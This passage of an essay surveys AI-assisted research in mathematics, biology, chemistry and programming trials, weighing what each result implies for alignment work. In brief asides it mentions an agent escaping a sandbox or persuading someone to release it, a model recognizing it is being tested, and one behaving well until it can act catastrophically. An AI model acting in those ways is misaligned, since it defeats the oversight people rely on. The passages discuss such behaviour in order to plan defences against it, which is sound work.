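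Nobody yet understands the whole proof well enough to explain it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's unfinished 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the original hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people have "digested" them, and puts this one last.

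On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had already spent months on the draft, but according to Torres, readers with AI models found problems in it in about eight hours. Although nobody could read the other proof, mathematicians had better reason to trust it than Masullo's.

### Formalizing what people already knew

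AI has also become much faster at formalizing old proofs. In May 2026, Meta published what it described as formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, which turned out to be full of errors. By early September, a swarm of Claude agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. On November 9, Anthropic announced that its agents could now do the job in 30 hours. That is about nine times faster, but the cost may not have fallen as much, since the speedup could have come partly from using more agents.

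The start-up Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages by many authors. No one person had ever understood all of it. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, which is a good sign for mathematicians' informal reviewing. Such reviewing may work less well in alignment research. Many other results depended on the classification, so a serious mistake in it had many chances to come to light.

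The classification also shows how hard it can be to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means, and many of those definitions are missing from Mathlib. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A proof would be much weaker evidence that a new theorem had been stated correctly, because nobody knows in advance what the result should be.

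Avigad and colleagues are less impressed by speed. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so they think a formalization is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics, and they expect little further use for Anthropic's code. They describe how a company called Math, Inc. formalized a sphere-packing result that another team was already working on. The team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, found it wasn't worth the trouble, threw it away, and then did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

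### High-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*. Number theorists care about its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both fractions. Starting from one rational point, you can often construct infinitely many others by drawing lines through the curve. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to reach them all, and nobody knows whether there is an upper limit on the rank across all elliptic curves.

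Mathematicians found a curve of rank at least 29 in 2024, 18 years after finding one of rank at least 28. In September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was fairly simple, but both of them know the field well. By November the record was 32.

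The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), so AI took a human method further than people had. The problem suits this approach because there is a clear number to raise, and anyone can check a new record by confirming that the points lie on the curve and are independent. The Riemann proof also involved new ideas, so AI isn't always limited to extending existing methods. But breaking even a famous record isn't by itself evidence of a new idea.

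The nearest equivalent in alignment is searching for a better version of an existing method, such as a probe for deception. Agents might improve such a method quickly without being able to invent a new one. They would also have to rely on a score that is much easier to game than a list of points on a curve.

### Proofs about software

Software security is closer to what an alignment team needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, because no one can prove that faulty code is secure.

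A proof about a program can cover every input in a given range, including those nobody would think to test. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Until now, results like this took years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

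The RISC-V example also shows how much such a proof leaves open. It covers only memory errors, so the programs could still give wrong answers or leak a password. It also covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and inputs up to a certain size. Somebody had to decide that a proof with these limits would be useful, and users have to know what the limits are.

Machine-checked proofs about software could be valuable for AI safety fairly soon. Companies run research agents in sandboxes, which are software environments that limit what an agent can reach. People know how to state the properties a sandbox should have, such as "no program inside can write to a file outside." A proof of such a property would hold even if the agent inside were trying to escape. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, as long as they had checked the statement being proved and the assumptions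 about the hardware. An agent could still persuade someone to let it out, or do harm with access it was supposed to have.

### What mathematicians expect to keep

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Other mathematicians accept much of this and ask what is left for them to do.

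Mark Braverman of Princeton argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that choosing which questions are worth asking becomes a central part of a mathematician's job when machines can produce proofs easily. Solving a famously hard problem used to settle whether the work was important, but in his view it no longer does. He thinks AI can help people explore the options, but that in principle "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

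Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, also expect mathematicians to keep formulating and ranking questions, even if they contribute little to the proofs. But they concede that AI may eventually do this better too. Avigad and colleagues put more weight on concepts. They argue that someone who formalizes a theory by hand often notices that a definition could be simpler or more useful, and that this improvement may be worth more than the checked proof. They complain that most of the write-ups in OpenAI's release are impenetrable, and contrast them with Anthropic's earlier work on the zeros of the zeta function, which other mathematicians later built on.

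These are views about what the profession should value, from people with a stake in its future, and none is based on measuring how well AI chooses problems or builds concepts. Braverman's point holds for only some questions in alignment. People have to decide for themselves what they want AI systems to do. But whether a particular honesty test predicts a model's behavior after release is a factual question, and an AI might be better or worse than people at choosing the test.

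Understanding a proof also matters more for some uses than for others. The user of a secure sandbox can rely on a proof that nobody has read, as long as it proves the right statement, but a researcher who wants to adapt a result to next year's model needs to know why it works.

### Which alignment questions could Lean settle?

AI's record in mathematics applies to an alignment question only if someone can state the question precisely without losing what people care about. Carlsmith lists proofs alongside experiments as ways to settle disputes, but a proof can only settle a dispute about the statement it proves.

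Some theoretical alignment work already consists of results whose proofs a machine could check, such as theorems about when the honest strategy wins a debate between AI systems. AI agents could probably prove many such theorems and vary the assumptions about the judge to find out which are necessary.

A trained model is also a precise object, a very long calculation with fixed weights. Someone could therefore prove or refute a statement such as "for every input in this range, this output stays below this limit", although a proof might be extremely hard for a large model. But few of the things people worry about take this form. Proving that "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" would require formal definitions of "help" and "weapon" that cover all possible texts.

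Suppose a team defines an honest model as one whose answers always agree with what a probe detects inside it, and an agent proves in Lean that a certain model meets this definition. The proof could be correct and the model still dishonest, because the probe is only a proxy for what the model has the information to recognize as true. The stray zero in Fermat's Last Theorem was the same kind of error, but it is easier to catch because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says, so an expert can compare the code with it. Researchers have no agreed definition of honesty to use for such a comparison, and writing one is among the conceptual problems they most want help with.

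Lean might still help with arguments it cannot settle, because it rejects proofs that use unstated assumptions and can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Rubinstein's guide does something similar on paper by naming the thirteen claims the argument still needs. If agents had to set out the reasoning in a safety assessment this way, a reviewer could see, for example, that ten studies all relied on the model behaving the same way whether or not it suspects a test. That would catch some of the shared assumptions that worry Bowkis and colleagues. It would miss any hidden in the definitions, and people would still have to judge whether each listed assumption is true.

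## Biology and chemistry, where the laboratory gives the verdict

A mathematician can run a Lean proof through a checker and usually have an answer within a day. A biologist who wants to know whether a new protein sticks to its target has to make the protein and measure it. This takes longer and costs more, and people can still misread the measurement. In these ways, most alignment research is more like laboratory science than mathematics.

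### Predictors and agents

Much of AI's reputation in biology comes from AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up proteins. Researchers used to have to measure each shape, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but for many purposes they can now skip that step. Specialized predictors of this kind work at such a scale that one release included 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

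A protein structure predictor replaces one measurement in a study that somebody else has planned. It doesn't choose the protein or work out what its shape means for a disease. *ProCyon* (Queen, Calef and Zitnik, 2024), which describes another protein model, says that structure prediction has advanced significantly but that predicting what proteins do in the body is still an open problem.

Agents are meant to plan whole studies, and scientists were trying to build them long before language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes a system called Adam that came up with hypotheses about yeast, tested them with laboratory robots, analyzed the results and started again. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast cells. Adam drew its hypotheses from a computer model of yeast biology,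 so it couldn't have moved on to eye disease. Agents built on language models get their ideas from published papers, so they can switch subjects in this way.

AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can run a research project. The systems below did more of the work, and in each case it matters which steps people still did themselves.

### Proteins designed by a general model

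Many drugs are proteins that stick to one target in the body and block it. To design one, a researcher needs a shape that fits against the target, a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape, and a way to choose which designs are worth making. Biologists have specialized AI models for all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can also design proteins, using reasoning and ordinary code.

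In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind them. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, the model first proposed how the receptor and the new protein might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would allow that interaction. Specialized models then supplied the sequences and picked the candidates to test, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's partner Onava made the proteins and measured whether they bound. In a second experiment, the models wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies.

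| What the models designed | Tested | Bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New sequences for pieces of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The success rate was much higher when the models had an existing antibody to start from. Among the new small proteins, results also varied a lot by target. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successful designs bound the same target, and only one bound the hardest target.

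An 11% success rate is useful, since a laboratory can test a few hundred proteins and keep the ones that work. It is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design tool, but that figure comes from an earlier, separate experiment. The 11% is also the combined result of GPT-6.2 and the specialized models that wrote and filtered the sequences. To find out how much GPT-6.2 contributed, OpenAI would have to keep those models fixed, replace GPT-6.2's shapes with RFdiffusion's, and test both sets of proteins on the same targets.

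OpenAI did make direct comparisons on a computer, and the results were more favorable. In a task that required building a protein around a given piece of structure, 43.7% of the designs from the company's best internal model met the criteria, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model behind the new binders, scored slightly below RFdiffusion in the same evaluation. OpenAI cautions that its models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks. OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* called computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

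Onava's laboratory tests establish only whether these proteins bind their targets, which is an early step in developing a drug. A protein that binds its target may also bind many others, fall apart in the blood, or have no effect on the disease.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist starts earlier in a project, with the choice of hypothesis. A scientist writes a research goal, and one agent drafts hypotheses from the literature while another reviews them. An AI then compares the hypotheses in pairs, judging which is better, and each gets a rating like a chess player's. Another agent keeps improving the highest-rated hypotheses.

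*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests of some of Co-Scientist's proposals. One goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five slowed or killed leukemia cells in a dish.

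The specialists' choice contributed to that success, so the team also had Co-Scientist rank drugs without expert feedback or extra data, and asked it for drugs with no earlier evidence that they worked against this cancer. Experts reviewed the list and picked the top three for testing. One of them, KIRA6, worked. Halving growth in one type of leukemia cell took one-eighteenth as much KIRA6 as in the non-leukemia cells used for comparison.

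The other cell types make KIRA6 look less promising:

| Cells | KIRA6 needed to halve growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

In two of the four leukemia types, a dose strong enough to work would harm the comparison cells more than the leukemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may suit only some forms of the disease. They may be right, but they reached this interpretation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

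In a second project, on liver scarring, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, each about a different group of proteins that switch genes on and off. Drugs aimed at two of the three groups reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, without poisoning them. One of these drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval as a cancer treatment. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, is using Co-Scientist to look for more drugs, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026).

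These are good results for such short lists, but neither project had a comparison group. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at some dose. If the specialists had picked five drugs without Co-Scientist, two or four of them might have worked.

Gottweis and colleagues relied mostly on opinions when they compared Co-Scientist with alternatives. Experts ranked its proposals against those of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give 2.5, so with only 11 goals this is hardly evidence that its proposals are better. Its advantage over human experts' best guesses was measured by its own rating system, in which an AI is the judge.

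The most striking test of Co-Scientist involved a result it couldn't have looked up, because the microbiologists who found it hadn't yet published it. They had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between very different species of bacteria. The DNA can use the tails of many different viruses to get into cells. Given a little background, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. The scientists needed years, but those years included the experiments that showed the explanation was true, while somebody would still have had to test Co-Scientist's hypothesis. The usual comparison between the two days and the years, which *Scientific slop* (an October 2026 article on AI and genomics) repeats, doesn't account for this difference.

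### Robin and the size of an effect

Robin, an AI system from the research organization FutureHouse, both proposes experiments and analyzes the results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. Its top-ranked mechanism involves cells at the back of the eye that swallow debris, and Robin suggested looking for drugs that make them swallow more. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs. The researchers tested the top five, and one, Y-27632, worked. Robin then recommended an experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which works in the same way as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan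 already prescribe for glaucoma.

People did all the laboratory work and made a few scientific decisions. For example, they fed the cells fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had suggested, because beads were easier to get. They also told Robin what kind of analysis to run, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis agent depends heavily on instructions written by experts.

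The idea was a fairly small step from what scientists knew. One of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps such cells swallow debris, although nobody had proposed this class of drug for dry macular degeneration on those grounds. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers said the idea wasn't a bold leap like those AI has made in Go. One of them, Andrew White, was happy for people to call it obvious in retrospect, since that meant they believed it.

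In the 2025 preprint, Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the lab in the loop*, a news summary of the work, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, so the team may have redone the analysis.

Such differences are possible because the instrument measures tens of thousands of particles one at a time, and an analyst has to decide which of them are single living cells and which are debris, clumps or dead cells. Experts draw these boundaries differently, and Robin draws them differently from one run to the next. Robin can therefore run ten separate analyses and combine them, which averages out differences between runs but doesn't correct a mistake that all ten make.

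Everyone who analyzed the data agreed that the drug helped, which is enough to choose which drug to study next. But whether the true figure is 7.5 or 1.75 matters a lot when deciding if the effect is large enough to help a patient.

The work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the published version adds validation in human retinal cells. No one has yet shown that the treatment works in patients.

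### Kosmos: right about the data, less often about its meaning

A scientist gives Kosmos, a system from the related company Edison Scientific, a dataset and a goal. Kosmos then spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, but it does no laboratory work. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes reports that link every statement to the code or paper that supports it.

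Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, measured how accurate those statements are. They asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the evidence Kosmos had cited. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of them.

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
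| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The drop for interpretation is probably real, since a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Its size is much less certain because, with only 19 statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Mitchener and colleagues think the main cause is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. It also tends to make excessively strong claims. In one run, which used measurements from the brains of cooled mice, Kosmos correctly found that the levels of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had changed. Its numbers for the main ones almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. It then concluded that the cells were recycling old building blocks rather than making new ones. The data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at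 one moment, which can't show how fast cells were making it, so supporting that conclusion would have required a different experiment.

Kosmos's academic partners estimated that they would have needed about six months to produce the findings of a full run. Mitchener and colleagues also estimated 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers and two hours for each analysis. This second estimate counts all the work Kosmos did, whether or not it was worth doing, and a scientist with a clear idea of the problem might have skipped most of the papers.

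Neither estimate subtracts the time people spend checking. A Kosmos report presents three or four discoveries, each resting on about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of the 25 would be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which ones. The links help readers trace a claim, but Mitchener and colleagues say no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

Of seven findings that Mitchener and colleagues highlight, three match results that human scientists had reached separately and four add something new. One of the new findings is that certain brain cells may be vulnerable in old age because they display a chemical signal that prompts immune cells to eat them. The people who had collected the data had missed this explanation. The pattern behind it showed up again in another group's data, though the effect was smaller. That supports the pattern but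 doesn't establish the explanation, which would have to be tested in an experiment on living cells or animals.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

Chemists have automated more of the physical work than biologists have, and some systems use a language model for the planning. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes Coscientist (distinct from Google's similarly named system), which can search the literature, plan a chemistry experiment and write the code to carry it out. ChemCrow connects a language model to chemistry software so that the model can plan how to make a molecule.

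The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is the best-known robotic laboratory. It tried to make solid compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed how to make each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the product from X-ray measurements. If the product was wrong, the system tried another recipe. The abstract of the 2023 paper, which QxMD reproduces, reported that the lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

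Outside chemists soon disagreed. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded, in the preprint version, that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The problem was mostly with the identification. Atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern, so X-rays that bounce off it are strong at some angles and weak at others. To identify a powder, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the X-ray pattern it should give, and adjusts the details until the calculation fits the measurement as well as possible. The A-Lab had automated this process, called Rietveld refinement.

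More than one crystal structure can fit the same X-ray data well. Suppose a crystal has two metals arranged on a grid like a chessboard. In an ordered crystal, the metals alternate like the two colors. In a disordered one, either metal can be in any square. The strongest X-ray signals come from the grid and look much alike in both cases. A few extra signals usually distinguish the ordered crystal, but they can be very weak.

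The A-Lab's targets came from predictions that included only ordered structures, because disordered ones are much harder to calculate. So the software looked for an ordered compound and found a reasonable fit, but the powder was often a disordered compound that chemists already knew. Leeman and colleagues estimate that this happened in two thirds of the claimed successes.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, posted more data in December 2023 to argue that the laboratory had made the reported compounds. But he also wrote, according to Chemistry World, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He added that the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do with its samples.

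In a later *Author Correction* in *Nature*, the team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) acknowledged the concerns about both the identification and the claims of novelty. They went through the X-ray data by hand and, according to Briefly's summary of the notice, *Author correction*, confirmed the system's conclusions for 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

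The A-Lab team, which reported 36 successes out of 40, and Leeman and colleagues, who found no new materials, were largely answering different questions. The A-Lab team counts a synthesis as a success if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard the laboratory worked well. Leeman and colleagues asked whether chemists had made the material before, so they counted a known disordered version as a failure. The word "novel" in the original paper made it easy to mistake a successful synthesis for a new material.

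The A-Lab's automation of physical lab work is impressive. It got through more than three targets a day, and its recipes mostly worked. It was much less reliable at recognizing what it had made, and its errors were systematic. Ten more analyses by software that considered only ordered structures would have been wrong in the same way, like the ten safety studies that all share one false assumption.

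Newer systems deal with part of this. Kosmos lets a reader trace each claim to its source, and Robin's repeated analyses show how much a result depends on analytic choices. Co-Scientist has an agent that searches the literature to check whether an idea is new, which might have caught some of the compounds that were already known. But none of these features would make an agent consider a possibility that is missing from its methods, such as disorder in a crystal, so someone has to know to check for it.

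### Proposing, testing and interpreting

In these projects, AI sped up proposing candidates more than testing them. Co-Scientist has worked on more than 200 research goals, but the team tested its ideas in the laboratory in only three areas, and says large-scale testing isn't feasible because experiments are slow and expensive. Robin could have listed 300 drugs as easily as 30, but the researchers would still have tested only five. Consistent with this, Clinical Laboratory International reports that the Co-Scientist and Robin papers both call for closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative results, which scientists often leave unpublished. None of these studies timed the same project with and without AI, so the evidence is indirect.

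Robots could ease this limit, as the A-Lab shows, though so far mainly for experiments that repeat the same few operations. Growing miniature livers is harder to automate than heating powders. Nobody can speed up a drug trial much if patients take two years to show a benefit.

People were most needed to decide what a measurement meant. Kosmos was least accurate at this, Robin's first estimate of the drug's effect was four times the human estimate, and the A-Lab's software mistook known compounds for new ones. These are three different kinds of error, which makes it less likely that they all come from a quirk of one system. But all three systems are old by current standards. The A-Lab dates from 2023, and the reports on Robin and Kosmos date from 2025. Better models may make fewer of these errors, so the Kosmos check is worth repeating with a 2026 model and several hundred statements.

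If both findings hold beyond the laboratory, we would expect agents doing machine-learning research to produce more ideas and variations than anyone can properly validate, and to report what they measured more accurately than why it happened. The second prediction is more informative because agents can run machine-learning experiments themselves, on computers. If they still make most of their mistakes in interpretation, slow laboratories can't be the reason.

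### Does alignment have a laboratory test?

Alignment researchers can also run experiments, usually much faster than a biologist can grow cells. For faults that show up in ordinary use, such as flattery, testing a current model is reasonably comparable to testing cells in a dish.

Biologists also know how often results in a dish fail to carry over to patients. Binimetinib, one of the leukemia drugs that Co-Scientist proposed, stopped cancer cells at very low doses. In an earlier clinical trial, it had done little on its own for patients whose leukemia had certain mutations and had already resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested it for patients who hadn't been treated yet, a use that remains untested. Doctors know about the earlier failure because they ran a trial with a limited number of patients and the option to stop.

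For some alignment problems, a company can do something similar by releasing a model to a few users and watching closely. This works when the harm is small and visible. It doesn't work if the model, unlike leukemia cells, recognizes that it is being tested, or if it behaves well until it has a chance to do something catastrophic.

Laboratory scientists also test an instrument on samples of known composition before trusting it, and this habit carries over better to alignment research. If the A-Lab team had tested its software on known disordered compounds, the software would probably have misidentified many of them, and the team could have found the flaw before publishing. Alignment researchers can do the same with models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and they can make as many of these as they like. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

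The tests of Co-Scientist and Kosmos on unpublished results, which resemble Carlsmith's proposed string theory experiment, are also worth copying. An alignment team could give agents the data from a finished but unpublished study and compare the agents' conclusions with its own. This would directly test how well the agents interpret data from real alignment problems, but only where the team's own conclusions were right.

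## Trials and surveys of people working with AI

None of the projects in biology and chemistry timed the same work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this for programming in early 2025, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in projects the programmers already worked on. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

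The tools in this trial are long out of date. Most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial is still worth knowing about because the programmers didn't notice that the tools had slowed them down, even afterwards.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
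| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| The programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

### What random assignment adds

Programmers normally choose to use AI on tasks where they expect it to help. If those tasks go faster, the tool may have helped, or the tasks may have been easier. Deciding by coin flip whether AI is allowed on each task spreads easy and hard tasks about evenly between the two groups. Apart from chance, any difference in average time then comes from being allowed to use AI.

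A self-report has no comparison group, so a programmer who has just finished a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

The programmers also had to describe each task before the coin flip. Otherwise, someone with AI could split one job into three and appear to have done more. AI can also inflate the amount of code written per task. Kwa looked at ten programmers in the trial who had done tasks both with and without access to AI, and his rough central estimate was that they added 1.8 times as many lines of code when they could use it. A task that takes 1.19 times as long and produces 1.8 times as much code yields about 50% more code per hour, so METR would probably have reported a large gain if it had counted lines of code.

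Because the trial had only 16 people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average, so they already knew much of what an AI system would have to work out. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and concluded that many of these were specific to the setting.

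### Programmers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. This time AI seemed to help. When they could use it, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

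METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helps, and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, which one compared to walking across the city after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

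Holding back tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the others. A trial of all ten would measure a saving of 20%. If the programmer holds back two of the four, the trial would measure a saving of only 12.5%, even with perfect randomization.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data on the tasks that programmers did submit. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. So the programmers could predict to some extent where AI would help, and the tasks they held back were probably among those where it would have helped most.

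Timing the work had also become harder. A programmer who gives a job to an agent often does something else while waiting, and it isn't clear which task that time should count toward.

### Two models and one task

A newer design avoids several of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave all participants eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

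Participants in this pilot could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. The task is also closer to alignment research than fixing bugs in old software. For example, a team that tries fifty ways of training a chatbot to flatter its users less will run a fine-tuning script at least fifty times.

METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, mainly to try out the method, so the 1.8 is a rough figure. It compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6, and doesn't show how much faster they are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference on this task, Fable 5 makes people 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI, but if Opus 4.6 already makes them 1.5 times as fast, the figure for Fable 5 is about 2.7.

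The two groups could also have ended up with nearly the same result. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes to run at first, the Opus group gets it down to 20 minutes by the end of the day, and the Fable group reaches 20 minutes after 4.4 hours but only 19 by the end. The speed-up would still be 1.8, although the remaining 3.6 hours with the better model would have cut the script's running time by just one more minute.

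Comparing the two groups doesn't show how much the people contributed either, because Fable 5 might have done as well alone. METR had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, so this task is very close to the crisp end of the scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Trials like these time a small number of people on individual tasks. Researchers studying the effects of AI across a whole company over a year or more usually can't assign its use at random.

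In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (changes to a program that the team has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had almost doubled by the end, ten months after the announcement.

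He and colleagues measured the change in each developer's output, then subtracted the change among fellow developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while those fellow developers go from 10 to 11, the method attributes about three of the extra four to AI. Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were far more productive even before they started using it.

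He et al. found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing, doubling after about nine months. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, and smaller pull requests don't explain the rest, because the added ones were larger than before. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. If they tended to start just as a busy project began, some of the measured gain would come from the project rather than from AI. He et al. therefore consider the gain well supported but its exact size uncertain.

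Several differences help reconcile these results with METR's first trial. The gain was mostly in newer code, with almost none in old code, and METR had tested people on large, mature projects. The gain also grew with practice, which many of METR's programmers lacked, and the models had improved a lot by 2026. Alignment experiments often start from fairly new and small codebases, so the researchers who run them probably get more help with coding than METR's programmers did.

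The downside appeared in code review, where each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. People at this company seem to have checked each change less closely, although we might expect them to spend more time on checking as everything else speeds up, if checking is a step that AI can't yet take over.

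The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat. This is more reassuring for the company than it would be for an alignment team, because a serious bug in a product usually annoys a customer sooner or later, while a bug in an experiment may just produce a slightly wrong number that looks plausible.

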